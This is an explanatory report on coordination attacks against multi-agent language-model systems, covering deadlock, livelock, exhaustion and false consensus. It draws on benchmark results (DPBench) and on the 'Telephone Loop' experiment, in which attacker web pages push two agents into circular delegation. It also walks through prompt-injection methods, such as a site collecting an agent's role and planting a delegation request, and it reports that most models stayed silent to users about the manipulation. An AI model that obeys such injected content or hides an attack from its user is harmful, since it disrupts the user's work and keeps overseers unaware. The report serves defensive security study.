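# Coordination attacks on multi-agent LLM systems: deadlock, resource exhaustion and consensus manipulation

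## How language-model agents work together, and what it means to attack their coordination

A large language model is a program that produces text in response to text. An agent runs such a model in a loop. The model gets instructions, some memory and a set of tools, and picks an action. The surrounding software carries out the action and gives the model the result before it picks the next one. A multi-agent system runs several agents on one task. The agents divide the work, send each other messages, check each other's output and sometimes vote. They need rules for who waits for whom, who may hand work to whom, and what counts as a decision. A coordination attack uses those rules to make the group wait forever, work endlessly or agree on something false, while each agent behaves roughly as designed.

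*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, calls a system multi-agent when more than one agent operates in it and the agents can affect each other's actions or knowledge. They can do this through any channel, such as a message, a structured request from one program to another, or a folder that two agents read and write.

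In mid-2026 Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of companies and found that few connect agents to each other by design. Coding tools were the main exception. Some of them start several worker agents in parallel, with another agent dividing the work among them. Customer-service systems often have a router that passes a query to a specialist agent, but usually only one agent is active at a time.

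### A planner, a researcher, a coder and two reviewers

Suppose an online shop wants its website to show prices in foreign currencies and gives the job to five agents. The planner splits up the job, asking the researcher to find a suitable exchange-rate library (a package of ready-made code) and the coder to write the feature. It then sends the code to two reviewers, who each vote to approve or reject it. The planner releases the code only if both approve. If either rejects it, the code goes back to the coder with comments for another round. All five agents can read and write a shared notebook, where the researcher leaves its findings.

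The planner here is the orchestrator, which divides a task, assigns the parts and collects the results. An orchestrator can be an agent, as it is here, or an ordinary program. In a delegation, one agent gives another a subtask and usually waits for the answer. The coder and the researcher can also delegate to each other by asking questions.

A system's topology is the pattern of which agents can message which others. Common topologies are the chain, the star with an orchestrator in the middle, and the full mesh, in which every agent can message every other. The shop has a star with one extra link between the coder and the researcher. The notebook adds links that a diagram of message routes would omit, because what the researcher writes there reaches both reviewers even though the researcher can't message them.

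*Position* (He, Xing and colleagues, 2026) represents a topology as two lists for each agent, one of the agents it may receive messages from and one of the agents it may send them to. It adds a separate trust component, which determines whether an agent should accept an incoming message. Most existing frameworks lack this component, and their agents act on messages without checking them, so the shop's coder will build on whatever the notebook contains.

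*Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) describes the orchestrator as a single point of trust, because the workflow exists only as a series of the orchestrator's decisions, and anyone who misleads it can redirect everything downstream. But without a central agent to enforce a stopping rule, a debate can go in circles until it has used up the available computing budget. Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) point out in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* that two systems with the same topology can differ greatly in security, depending on how they handle identity, authority, shared state and joint decisions.

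### Safety and liveness

Distributed-systems researchers divide a protocol's requirements into safety and liveness. Safety means that the system never makes a decision that breaks its own rules. Liveness means that it eventually finishes or reaches a decision. A single log entry can prove a safety failure, such as a bad release, but no finite log can strictly prove a liveness failure, because the group might have finished a minute after the log ended. In practice, operators set a deadline and treat missing it as a failure.

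| Attack | In the shop's system | Property it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Deadlock | The coder waits for the researcher to name a library version, while the researcher waits for the coder to say which version the site needs | Liveness |
| Exhaustion | The researcher opens one document after another, or the planner keeps issuing subtasks, until the budget is gone | Liveness |
| False consensus | Both reviewers approve code that rests on a flawed library | Safety |
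| Stalled voting | One reviewer rejects every version and the rounds never end | Liveness |

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) defines livelock as a state in which agents stay active and keep reacting to one another but make no progress. The difference from deadlock matters mostly for diagnosis in warehouse robots, but with language-model agents it also affects the bill, because an agent that sits waiting costs little while one that keeps talking adds a charge with every message.

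False consensus can occur without breaking the approval rule. When both reviewers approve the flawed code, the planner still satisfies "release nothing without two approvals". For this to count as a failure, the shop's safety requirement must also cover correctness, which a program can't check as easily as it can count two votes.

The two properties also conflict. A system that never releases anything is perfectly safe but useless. *Reality-Aware Social Choice* (2017) illustrates the conflict with votes that include fake voters, known as sybils. Safety there means that the sybils can't change the status quo against the will of the genuine voters, and liveness means that the genuine voters can change it against the will of the sybils. Requiring a larger majority for change improves safety but reduces liveness. The work it reports on can assure liveness with up to a third of the voters fake.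 The shop's two-approval rule strongly favours safety. It stops one bad reviewer from pushing code through alone, but it also lets that reviewer block code forever.

Sometimes an attacker can turn a delay into a wrong decision. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) describes safety checks that run under a time limit so that they can't delay a response indefinitely. If an adversary slows the check past the limit, the response goes out unchecked. The shop would have this problem if its planner treated ten minutes of silence from a reviewer as approval.

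### Four positions for an attacker

The weakest attacker is the publisher, who can only put content where agents will read it, such as a web page, a documentation file or a forum post. The publisher has no account on the system and no contact with any agent. *From Monoliths to Swarms* (Malla and Siby, 2026) studies web-browsing agents that are all benign, with an adversary who controls only web pages. Even so, the openings it identifies in multi-agent designs include runaway delegation, in which handovers form a cycle and use up the budget, and coordination instability, in which several agents write to shared state or issue delegated calls that the protocol can't resolve. To attack the shop, a publisher would write a page about exchange-rate libraries and wait for the researcher to find it.

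The tool operator runs a service that the agents call, such as a search engine or the exchange-rate feed. Unlike a publisher, who writes something once, a tool operator answers every call and can respond slowly, change the answer each time, or give false answers only to callers that look like the right target. Agents tend to accept those answers as true. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, gives the usual order of authority as developer, operator, user and then environment, but observes that most implementations treat text from the environment as highly trusted. Chu calls this principal trust inversion.

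An attacker can also have their own agent join the group. The shop might hire an outside reviewer through a marketplace and give it a vote, access to the notebook and the right to ask questions. The attacker controls this agent completely without having to break in. Where admission is easy, one attacker can bring several agents. He et al. expect new protocols for communication between agents to put agents from different sources into one system, some of them without proper verification. Judging by the companies that Reid et al. spoke to, this mostly hasn't happened yet.

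The strongest attacker is the insider, who takes over an existing member, for example by altering its instructions or supplying a model with hidden behaviour. In distributed-systems theory, a participant that may do anything is called a Byzantine agent, and there are voting rules meant to survive a limited number of them. An insider is especially effective where no party sees the whole workflow. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (2026) considers systems of this kind, in which each agent chooses the next one. A malicious member can change the objective, add its own subtasks, tamper with intermediate results or steer work towards less capable agents, and it's hard to work out afterwards which member did it.

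This order of power is rough. Chu notes that such classes of actor don't form a strict ranking, because each exposes different parts of the system. For example, a search service that every agent relies on could do more damage than one admitted reviewer with one vote. An attacker who rewrites messages in transit doesn't fit neatly into any of the four classes, but has much the same effect on the receiving agent as one who controls the sender.

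The publisher, the tool operator and the admitted agent matter most for coordination attacks, since none of them has to take over a member of the group. Security research has often made stronger assumptions about the attacker. Malla and Siby compare their work with earlier studies of attacks on multi-agent systems, which they say assumed either that the attacker knew the group's structure, roles and tools or that a hostile agent was already inside.

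### What counts as compromising an agent

Only some of these attacks clearly work "without compromising any single agent", although they are commonly described that way.

An attack can succeed without compromising any agent. For example, a web page falsely states that a certain exchange-rate library has no known flaws. The researcher finds the page and records its content accurately in the notebook. The coder uses the library, and the reviewers check the code against the notebook and approve it. The researcher's model, instructions and goal are all intact. The failure lies in how the agents are arranged, because everyone who might have caught the error depends on the same unchecked source. Chu makes the general point that failures at this level are properties of the graph of interactions, so an agent can pass every test run on it alone and still be where an attack gets in.

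Prompt injection is harder to classify. It means placing text in material an agent reads so that the agent treats the text as an instruction. It works because the model receives its real instructions and the documents it consults as one stream of text, with no reliable way to tell which parts carry authority. Suppose the web page also contains a line telling readers to reject all code that uses a rival library, and a reviewer that opens the page starts rejecting that code.

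He and colleagues tested injection on a pair of agents handling banking tasks, a planner that writes a plan and an executor that carries it out. Malicious text that reached the planner together with the user's task achieved its aim in 87 to 92 per cent of cases. Text introduced after the executor had finished its work succeeded about 96 per cent of the time, but text inserted as the executor received the plan succeeded in at most 11 per cent of cases. In every condition the pair still completed more than 80 per cent of the original tasks, so a user who checked only whether the task was done would often have noticed nothing. The injected text aimed to leak private data and cause harmful actions, so these figures are weak evidence of how readily such text would stall a group of agents or change the result of a vote.

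There is a decent case that an agent that obeys injected text is compromised, since its goal is now the attacker's and the other members can't distinguish it from an agent that an insider controls. But the attacker hasn't touched the model or its standing instructions, and the agent returns to normal if the operator removes the text and starts a fresh run, unless the text was also saved in the notebook and carries over. It seems best to leave this as a borderline case, because some attacks are hard to classify. For example, a page might state that questions about currency formats belong with whichever agent writes the code. That could be information or an instruction, and a researcher that acts on it is only delegating, as the shop built it to do.

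The case is simpler in some experiments, where the experimenter writes hostile instructions directly into an agent's set-up. The attacker then controls that agent, as they would an admitted agent or an insider, so the phrase can at most describe the other members of the group. The following sections state whether the agents in each experiment were misinformed, injected or controlled.

### Where the threat catalogues put these attacks

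OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance for software, has a guide to threat modelling for multi-agent systems. In *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide*, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025) propose 17 more classes of threat. They judge that the guide misses ten of these and partly covers the other seven. None of the 17 is named for deadlock or resource exhaustion. The closest ones concern bad approvals, which threaten safety. In "hallucinated inference", an executor invents a function and the agent that verifies its work accepts it because of past trust. In "emergent collusion", the verifier accepts everything to keep success rates high. A planner can also force a task through over the verifier's objections, and confident wording can bias the verifier towards approval. Because the list supplements OWASP's guide, the guide may still cover threats that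 the list omits.

The catalogue by Nguyen and colleagues is much larger, with 193 threats in nine categories. No category is named for waiting or voting, and some entries that sound relevant are about something else. An entry on replanning loops describes an attacker who fakes a failure in one agent so that another uses a more powerful tool. An entry on majority voting concerns a single model that answers the same question several times, whereas the shop has two separate reviewers. A passage on shared records comes closer to describing a liveness attack. Agents that write to the same record collide, retry and collide again, and an attacker who times a burst of collisions can use up the permitted retries so that the work never completes.

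Each entry in a catalogue like this is a hypothesis. Nguyen and colleagues used generative AI to produce about 1,700 candidate threats, had a certified professional review them, and are still searching the literature for evidence on each. This is a sensible way to find threats worth testing, but it can't show whether an attack works or how often. Baek and colleagues warn against confusing threats that people have named with those they have tried. Of the 66 studies they reviewed, 22 ran a concrete attack on agents and released material that others can inspect, and most of that evidence comes from single agents. Attacks on liveness may have had even less attention. Chu finds that attacks on availability are rare across 116 papers and attributes this to agent systems seldom being the main target of such attacks, though the pattern would be the same if few researchers were looking for them.

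## Deadlock among agents with no attacker present

Agents can deadlock without anyone attacking them. Operating system designers met the same problem when they began to run several programs at once on machines with shared disks, tapes and files. *System Deadlocks* (Coffman, Elphick and Shoshani, 1971) surveyed what was known at the time, and textbooks still use its account of when deadlock occurs.

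In one example from Coffman and colleagues, a program is waiting for the disk channel, the connection through which programs reach the disk. A second program has the channel but is waiting for the first to finish updating a file, so neither can continue. The second program is waiting for information, which they count as a resource along with equipment. This makes the idea easy to apply to agents that wait for each other's answers.

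### Four conditions and a diagram

Suppose the online shop's coder and researcher each need to edit both the notebook and a settings file that lists the supported currencies. To avoid clashes, the software lets only one agent at a time open each of them. The coder opens the settings file, the researcher opens the notebook, and then each asks for the other one. All four of the classical conditions for deadlock now hold:

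1. Mutual exclusion: only one agent at a time can use each resource.
2. Hold and wait: an agent keeps what it has while it waits for more.
3. No preemption: nothing can take a resource from an agent before the agent has finished with it.
4. Circular wait: there is a closed chain of agents, each waiting for something that the next one holds.

Deadlock requires all four, so a designer can prevent it by removing any one.

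A wait-for graph shows the fourth condition. It has a dot for each agent and an arrow from each waiting agent to the agent it is waiting for. In the shop, the coder and the researcher have arrows to each other, which makes a cycle. The planner is waiting for the coder's work, and both reviewers are waiting for the planner, so the whole shop has stopped although only two agents are in the cycle. Everyone can continue if the coder gives up the settings file, but restarting the planner would leave the cycle in place.

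Coffman and colleagues draw their graph with resources as the nodes, but they also test for a cycle. A cycle always means deadlock if there is only one of each resource and the first three conditions hold, but it may not if some resources are interchangeable. Suppose the coder needs advice from either reviewer, and the first reviewer is waiting for the coder. The coder and the first reviewer form a cycle, but the second reviewer is free and can answer. An orchestrator can search for cycles while the agents work if it knows which agents are waiting for which.

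The third condition is hard to remove without losing work when the participants are language-model agents. According to *HiveMind* (2026), a single coding session may use 50,000 to 500,000 tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) over dozens of model calls. An agent that loses a call partway through usually can't recover, and restarting it discards its context when it has already changed files. Operators therefore have a reason to let agents keep the resources they hold.

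Locks are awkward too, because an agent may think for minutes between reading a file and changing it, and the other agents have to wait. *CoAgent* (Lyu and Zhang, 2026) proposes letting agents write immediately. The system fixes an order among the agents at launch and notifies an agent when another agent's change affects what it has read. The notified agent then judges whether its plan still works and repairs the parts that don't, while the software undoes any changes made in the wrong order. This avoids much of the waiting, but it relies on the model's judgement and on every tool having a way to reverse its actions, which is difficult for actions such as emailing a customer.

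### Livelock, starvation and timeouts

The standard illustration of these failures is the Dining Philosophers, a puzzle that Edsger Dijkstra set for an exam. Philosophers sit at a round table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If they all pick up their left fork and wait for the right one, they deadlock.

*No, you can't always get what you want*, a chapter in a University of Illinois coursebook, shows how an obvious fix for deadlock can fail in the dining philosophers problem. Each philosopher puts the left fork back if the right one is unavailable, then tries again. If they all move in step, they pick up and put down their left forks forever. This is livelock, which is harder to detect than deadlock because every participant looks busy. In starvation, by contrast, some participants make progress while at least one never gets a turn.

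A timeout shows only that a deadline has passed, and slow, deadlocked and livelocked agents can all miss the same deadline. If the shop's software makes an agent release its files after a five-minute timeout, the "no preemption" condition no longer holds and the deadlock ends. But if the coder and the researcher time out together and then reopen the same files together, the shop has livelock. Deadlock and livelock differ from a failure to agree on a value, where every agent may be free to act but the votes never settle.

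### Preventing the circle in advance

Coffman and colleagues describe three ways to rule out deadlock by design. A program can request everything it needs at once, but this leaves resources idle and is hard for an agent that discovers what it needs as it works. A program can release what it holds whenever a request is refused, which suits resources whose state is easy to save and restore. Or the designer can require every program to take resources in the same fixed order.

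The third method is usually called resource ordering. Suppose five agents, numbered 0 to 4, share forks f0 to f4. Agent 1 sits between f0 and f1, agent 2 between f1 and f2, and so on, with agent 0 between f4 and f0. Each agent must take its lower-numbered fork first. Agents 2, 3 and 4 take f1, f2 and f3, while agents 0 and 1 compete for f0. Nobody takes f4 first, so agent 4 can pick it up and eat. In general, an agent holding a fork only waits for one with a higher number. The fork numbers therefore rise along any chain of waiting agents, so the chain can never return to its start.

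The order has to cover every resource, including new ones, and every participant has to use the same numbering. An alternative, the Banker's Algorithm, grants a request only if every participant could still finish afterwards, but it requires each participant's maximum demand in advance. It has no known use in modern software, according to a University of Virginia page. Fixed rules are far more common, and where they aren't enough, operating systems tend to detect the deadlock, kill a program and restart it.

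### Language models at the table

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tests language models on the dining philosophers problem. In the main experiment, five agents running the same model share five forks for up to 30 timesteps. At each timestep, an agent can grab its left fork, grab its right fork, release what it holds or wait. It sees its own forks and whether the adjacent ones are free, but not the rest of the table. After an agent eats, the software returns both forks and the agent is immediately hungry again. The instructions ask the agents to avoid deadlock, eat as many meals as possible and share them fairly, and no agent is hostile, misinformed or subjected to prompt injection.

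In simultaneous mode, all five agents choose their actions based on the same snapshot of the table, and if two grab the same fork, the lower-numbered agent gets it. In sequential mode, they act one at a time and see what earlier agents did. Hasan and BusiReddyGari ran 20 or 30 episodes of each condition and also tested agents that moved at random. The ranges in brackets are 95 per cent confidence intervals.

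| Player | Deadlock, simultaneous | Deadlock, sequential |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% (11.2–46.9) | 0% (0–16.1) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55.0% (34.2–74.2) | 60.0% (38.7–78.1) |
| Grok 4.1 | 70.0% (48.1–85.5) | 25.0% (11.2–46.9) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 76.7% (59.1–88.2) | 0% (0–11.4) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.0% (74.4–96.5) | 0% (0–11.4) |
| Random moves | 13.3% (5.3–29.7) | 0% (0–11.4) |

In simultaneous mode, four of the five models deadlocked clearly more often than random moves did. GPT-5.2's interval overlaps the interval for random moves, so its deadlock rate may be no worse. It also produced more meals, 0.446 per timestep against 0.303 for random moves, while Gemini produced only 0.146.

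Random agents have an advantage here because they rarely all do the same thing. Hasan and BusiReddyGari attribute the models' failures to "convergent reasoning", in which identical agents in identical positions reach identical conclusions. In one three-agent episode, every copy of GPT-5.2 decided that a consistent order would help and took its right fork first. This resembles the textbook solution, a single ordering of all the forks, but each agent's right fork is a different one. When all the agents take their right forks at once, they create the circular wait that such an ordering would prevent.

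These rates come from particular models given a particular prompt, and PyPI's download page for *DPBench* lists no results for the models released since. The puzzle is also much simpler than real work. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* reports that leading coding agents lose nearly half their capability when they work in pairs, again with no attacker. Those tasks are closer to what the shop's agents do, but the result covers poor coordination in general and doesn't show how often agents block each other.

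### Why one message didn't help and a rule did

Letting the agents talk did not reduce deadlock at first. With one round of messages, Gemini's deadlock rate was 86.7 per cent (70.3–94.7), about the same as before, while GPT-5.2's rose from 25 to 65 per cent. In this set-up an agent sends its message along with its action, so its neighbours read the plan only after the agent has acted. In the early results, the agents' actions also matched their stated intentions only 29 to 44 per cent of the time.

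Gemini's deadlock rate fell to 0 per cent (0–16.1) with three rounds of messages and was 5 per cent (0.9–23.6) with five. In these conditions the agents also finished their discussion before anyone acted, so a neighbour's plan arrived while it was still useful. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of extra rounds from the effect of talking first. Giving Gemini a memory of the last few timesteps made no detectable difference, with rates between 80 and 90 per cent.

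A paragraph of instructions prevented deadlock as well as three rounds of discussion did. When Hasan and BusiReddyGari advised the agents to sometimes wait a turn or two before grabbing, Gemini's deadlock rate fell to 0 per cent (0–16.1). This technique, called symmetry breaking, gives identical agents a way to behave differently. When they instead asked each agent to predict its neighbours' moves, and suggested waiting if everyone seemed likely to grab, the rate was 5 per cent (0.9–23.6). With only the bare rules and no mention of coordination, the agents deadlocked in all 20 episodes and never ate.

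The most productive instruction was a parity rule. Even-numbered agents take their right fork first, odd-numbered agents take their left fork first, and no agent takes a second fork before getting the first. With the seating above, agents 0, 2 and 4 reach for f0, f2 and f4. Agent 1 also reaches for f0 and agent 3 for f2, but both lose the tie to a lower-numbered neighbour. That leaves f1 and f3 free, so on the next move agent 2 takes f1, agent 4 takes f3, and both eat. The five agents can't all wait on each other in a circle, because that would require all of them to hold the fork on the same side.

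Gemini's deadlock rate under this rule was again 0 per cent (0–16.1). Its 0.733 meals per timestep was the highest of any five-agent condition, but the meals were unevenly distributed. Following the rule by hand for 30 timesteps gives six meals each to agents 0 and 4, ten to agent 2 and none to agents 1 and 3, which starve because they lose every tie. The total of 22 meals matches the published rate, and the distribution reproduces the published fairness score.

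Hasan and BusiReddyGari call this condition "resource ordering", although the prompt assigns a side to each seat and never puts the forks in order. The assignment is safe because it happens to match a global order at this table (f0, f2, f4, f1, f3). But an agent that knows only "I'm even, so right first" can't use that rule to decide whether to take a settings file or a notebook first. The result shows that Gemini can follow a rule someone has already worked out for the table. The experiment didn't test the harder question of whether a group of agents could find a common order themselves, or keep to one as new resources appear.

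### How much of this is really deadlock

Some of the failures in the table weren't circular waits. In sequential mode, Claude waited on about 36 per cent of its turns, against about 11 per cent for Gemini, and many of its episodes reached the time limit. Hasan and BusiReddyGari counted these episodes as deadlocks. They attribute Claude's 60 per cent deadlock rate to this tendency to wait, which was milder in Grok, and think a prompt discouraging waiting would probably reduce it. When an agent waits beside a free fork, no other agent is blocking it, so a search for cycles in the wait-for graph would not detect the stall.

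It's also unclear which timeouts count. Not all of them can, because the agents are always hungry and every episode that avoids a full circle runs to the limit, including all of GPT-5.2's successful sequential ones. The criterion also can't be that some agent never ate, because that happens in every episode under the parity rule. Perhaps only episodes with no meals count. That would fit Claude's fairness score of 0.89 in sequential mode, because the benchmark gives a perfect fairness score when no agent eats.

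The benchmark may be too pessimistic about genuine circular waits. It declares deadlock and ends the episode as soon as every agent holds exactly one fork. But agents can release forks, so one of them might have broken the deadlock by putting its fork down on the next move. They might also all have released their forks together and started a livelock. Because the episode ends first, the benchmark doesn't test whether agents can notice a standstill and back off, which could matter a lot in practice.

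Group size has a large effect on deadlock rates. With ten agents, Gemini's rate fell from 90 to 10 per cent (3.5–25.6) and Llama's from 76.7 to 16.7 per cent (7.3–33.6). With three agents, even random play deadlocked about 60 per cent of the time, and Hasan and BusiReddyGari dropped that condition from their main results. The effect is easy to misread because a circular wait at a round table has to include everyone, so a larger table needs more agents to make the same choice. The University of Illinois chapter describes the same effect in ordinary programs.

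If five agents, choosing independently, have a one-in-five chance of all reaching the same way on each attempt, they have about an 89 per cent chance of deadlocking at least once in ten attempts. Ten agents with the same individual habits have a one-in-25 chance per attempt, or about 34 per cent over ten attempts. Much of the drop could therefore occur without the larger group coordinating any better. In most real systems, two agents are enough to make a cycle, as the coder and the researcher did, so adding agents is more likely to create opportunities for deadlock than to remove them.

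The most encouraging results, from longer discussions and better rules, all come from tests of Gemini 2.5 Flash with 20 episodes per condition. Zero deadlocks in 20 episodes is compatible with a true deadlock rate of up to about 16 per cent. I expect the parity rule to work for any model that follows it reliably, because the proof doesn't depend on the model. There is no similar proof that longer discussions would help other models.

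### Openings for an attacker

DPBench has no adversary, so any conclusion about attacks is an inference. Gemini deadlocked in nine out of ten episodes at first, but almost never did after changes that left the model and the forks the same. If harmless changes can affect a group that much, a small hostile change may be enough to cause deadlock in a group that is already close to it.

The change could be one of timing. Suppose the shop's researcher normally opens the notebook, calls the exchange-rate feed, and then opens the settings file, all within a few seconds and before the coder needs either file. If the feed's operator delays the reply by a minute, the coder has time to open the settings file and ask for the notebook. When the reply arrives, the researcher asks for the settings file, and each agent is now waiting for a file the other holds. The reply can be accurate, and neither agent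 has received a false statement or a hostile instruction.

An admitted agent can instead change who holds what. If four agents at the table each hold their left fork, the fifth decides whether there is a deadlock. Resource ordering prevents this only if every agent obeys it. Under the lowest-number-first rule, only agent 0 takes its right fork first, so if it starts with its left fork, f4, all five can end up holding their left forks. The parity rule is slightly more robust at this table because at least two agents have to break it to form a full circle.

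Coffman and colleagues distinguish between building such a rule into the system, so that no program can violate it, and asking programs to follow it as a convention. They note that IBM's OS/360 acquired some resources in a fixed order, yet programs could still use or misuse its locking commands to create a circular wait. A rule in an agent's prompt is also a convention. Software that refuses out-of-order requests would enforce the rule even against a hostile agent, but that agent could still take a file in the correct order and never release it. The University of Illinois chapter illustrates this with a malicious philosopher who keeps a permission to eat forever; stopping him requires someone with the power to revoke that permission.

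## Circular delegation caused by content from outside

Agents wait for each other's answers as well as for files, so a delegation usually adds an edge to the wait-for graph. An agent that can do only one thing at a time can't handle another agent's request while it waits.

Suppose the planner tells the coder to write the currency feature. The coder asks the researcher to choose a library and pauses. The researcher finds that the choice depends on which version of the programming language the website uses, so it asks the coder and pauses as well. The graph now has three arrows:

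- planner → coder
- coder → researcher
- researcher → coder

The last two form a cycle. The coder won't read the researcher's question until the researcher answers, and the researcher can't answer until the coder replies. The planner is blocked as a result. The four classical conditions for deadlock hold even though no agent has locked a file, with each agent's attention as the resource.

Networked software had this problem long before language models. Rowicki, Francalanza and Scalas (2025), in *Correct Black-Box Monitors for Distributed Deadlock Detection*, model programs that handle one request at a time. Each program is either ready for a request, working for a client, or locked, meaning it is working for one program while it waits for a reply from another. In the shop, the coder is working for the planner and waiting for the researcher. The researcher is working for the coder and waiting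 for the coder. A loop can be any length, and it forms when the last program in a chain of requests calls an earlier one that is still waiting. Rowicki and colleagues note that such loops arise more easily when different people maintain the programs and change them over time.

### The Telephone Loop

An attacker can create such a loop using only web pages. Malla and Siby demonstrated this on a crew of seven agents built with CrewAI, an open-source framework for groups of agents with different roles. A dispatcher passes the user's request to one of five specialists, which handle shopping, social media, forms, research and files. The seventh agent manages passwords. The specialists can delegate to each other and have instructions to do so when a task falls outside their field.

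In the attack, which Malla and Siby call the Telephone Loop, the user wants the crew to read customer reviews before buying a product. The shopping agent follows a link from the product page to a site that the attacker runs. The experiment assumes that the attacker has already placed this link. The site collects the shopping agent's role and gives that agent a reason to involve the research agent. The research agent then opens another of the attacker's sites, which uses the collected role to present a further step as the shopping agent's job. If the research agent delegates that step, the two agents are waiting for each other, although every request looks fairly ordinary by itself.

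Malla and Siby tested four models in three conditions, running 12 trials per model in each condition (144 in total). The "hardened" condition added security instructions to the agents' prompts, such as to ignore third-party directives in web content. In the "reasoning" condition, CrewAI made each agent write a plan before acting. The table gives the number of successful attacks out of 12, calculated from the published percentages.

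| Model | Baseline | Hardened | Reasoning | All conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 8 | 12 | 30 of 36 (83%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12 | 1 | 12 | 25 of 36 (69%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 18 of 36 (50%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 36 |

Hardening clearly helped Claude Sonnet 4.5. The other results differ from the baseline by at most two trials, which could easily be chance, so the experiment doesn't show that hardening helps the GPT models or that reasoning makes GPT-5.2 worse.

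Claude Sonnet 4.6 never reached the second site, and it warned the user in 92 per cent of trials. But it revealed its role to the first site in every baseline and reasoning trial, and withheld it only with the hardened prompt. Malla and Siby suspect that an attacker who knew the role could succeed with a less obvious second step, but they didn't test this.

The other models rarely told the user about the manipulation. The GPT models never did, even in trials where the attack failed, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so only with the hardened prompt, in a third of trials. A user would normally have seen only an unexplained technical error.

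Circular delegation can't work on a single agent, because it has no other agent to delegate to. This follows from the design of the attack, and Malla and Siby ran no single-agent trials of it. They did compare single agents with crews for two other attacks, which steal passwords and session data, and found that neither setup was consistently more vulnerable. GPT-5.4 gave away stored passwords in 11 per cent of trials as a single agent and 69 per cent as a crew, whereas GPT-5.2 leaked session data in 75 per cent of trials as a single agent and 47 per cent as a crew.

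### A crash rather than a deadlock

The Telephone Loop trials ended with an error, whereas a deadlocked system stands still until something intervenes. CrewAI treats a delegation as a tool call, so it records the call in the delegating agent's conversation and adds the other agent's reply as the result. When the research agent delegated back to the shopping agent, CrewAI started the shopping agent on the new task before its earlier call had a result. The model provider's interface rejects any conversation that contains an unanswered call, so the run crashed.

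Malla and Siby's software counted a trial as a success when this error appeared in the log. Other faults could also leave a call unanswered, and Malla and Siby report no trials with harmless pages, which would have shown how often this happens. Still, successes dropped from 12 to one when Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given a hardened prompt. This suggests that the pages caused most of the errors, since unrelated faults would probably have continued.

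The agents might well have avoided deadlock if the interface had accepted the conversation. CrewAI had already handed the new task to the shopping agent, which could have completed it and replied to the research agent, and the research agent could then have answered the original request. Although the graph contained a cycle, one of the agents in it was free to act. The Telephone Loop is therefore a denial of service through circular delegation, and it worked because the framework couldn't handle a call back into a waiting agent.

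The same pages could cause a different failure in another framework. If the framework queues new requests until the agent's current call returns, the two agents deadlock. If it starts a second copy of the shopping agent with an empty conversation, the copy can answer, but it might also visit the site and delegate again, creating more copies until the budget runs out. The crash is probably the least bad of these outcomes for the owner because it is quick and visible, although it loses the work in progress.

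### Whether the agents were compromised

These agents were injected by the definition of prompt injection used so far, because the second site contained a request to delegate and the research agent treated it as an instruction it had to follow. But the attacker controlled neither agent. Their models and standing instructions were intact, and they were still trying to get the user's reviews.

This is a weak form of compromise. An honest website might also require two people to confirm something, and a crew of agents that tried to comply could end up in the same loop. A filter that looks for agents pursuing hostile goals would find little here, because the harm comes from two agents delegating to each other, and each delegation looks reasonable.

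### Why the agents may not see the loop

In a loop of two agents, each has enough information to detect the loop. The research agent knows which agent gave it the task, so it could notice that it is about to delegate back to that agent. Malla and Siby think that as the agents summarised the site's demand for each other, they left out its untrusted origin, and the demand came to look like a genuine requirement.

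Longer loops are harder to detect because each agent has information about only its own part. Suppose the shop's researcher requests help from a documentation agent at another company, and the documentation agent sends the coder a query about which language version the website uses. The coder is waiting for the researcher and now has a query from an unfamiliar agent, with nothing to connect the two. The documentation agent has the researcher's request, but no information that the researcher is working for the coder.

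Agent2Agent, a protocol for delegating tasks between agents from different organisations, has this limitation. Google introduced it in 2025 and the Linux Foundation now governs it. *A2ABREAK* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) analysed version 1.0.0 of the specification and found that each agent receives the identity of its immediate caller but no information about earlier ones. The messages contain no identifier for the chain and no record of its length. The protocol also hides an agent's internal work from its clients by design, so the coder can't see which agents the researcher has asked.

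Lotfi and colleagues are mainly concerned with stolen credentials, since a user who receives a request for authorisation can't tell which agent in the chain it came from. The same lack of information about a request's origin prevents an agent from checking whether an incoming request descends from one of its own. An orchestrator can still find cycles among the agents it runs, but it can't trace a chain that passes through another company. Reconstructing the chain afterwards may also be difficult. Zheng and Zhang (2026) point out in *AgentRFC* that Agent2Agent doesn't require participants to keep audit records, though a company may choose to.

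Lotfi and colleagues list "Circular Delegation Deadlock" as one of 11 vulnerabilities in the protocol. Another is the lack of a timeout for a task that is paused until its client provides more information or authorisation. Both findings concern what the specification allows, and the researchers don't describe a deadlock in a running system. They searched a formal version of the specification with help from a language model, then three of them checked 16 candidates by hand and removed four false alarms and a duplicate. They built machine-checked models of three findings, but not of these two.

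### Why a timeout isn't enough

A timeout is the easiest remedy to add, but it breaks the cycle without removing the cause. If the coder stops waiting for the researcher after five minutes, it can read the researcher's question. It still needs a library, though, and the obvious next step is to ask the researcher again. Unless the coder has answered the researcher's question by then, the researcher still doesn't know the language version and asks again, which restarts the loop.

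Hostile web content makes this worse, because a retry sends the agents back to the same page. In the baseline condition, all 12 of Claude Sonnet 4.5's runs crashed, so restarting the crew would probably not have helped. Restarting might have helped with GPT-5.4, since the attack failed in five of its 12 runs. The system has to change something before it retries to keep the loop from returning, such as blocking the page or telling the agents which delegation failed and why.

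A timeout doesn't distinguish a deadlock from slowness, so it may also point to the wrong agent. In the shop, the planner's timeout may expire before the coder's. The planner would then report that the coder is slow, although both agents are in the loop.

### Passing on the list of callers

Software can prevent a simple delegation loop by attaching a list of callers to each request. The coder's request to the researcher would carry the list "planner, coder". Before the researcher delegates, the software adds the researcher to the list and checks whether the recipient is already on it. If the researcher is delegating back to the coder, the software refuses the request, and the researcher has to find another way to proceed.

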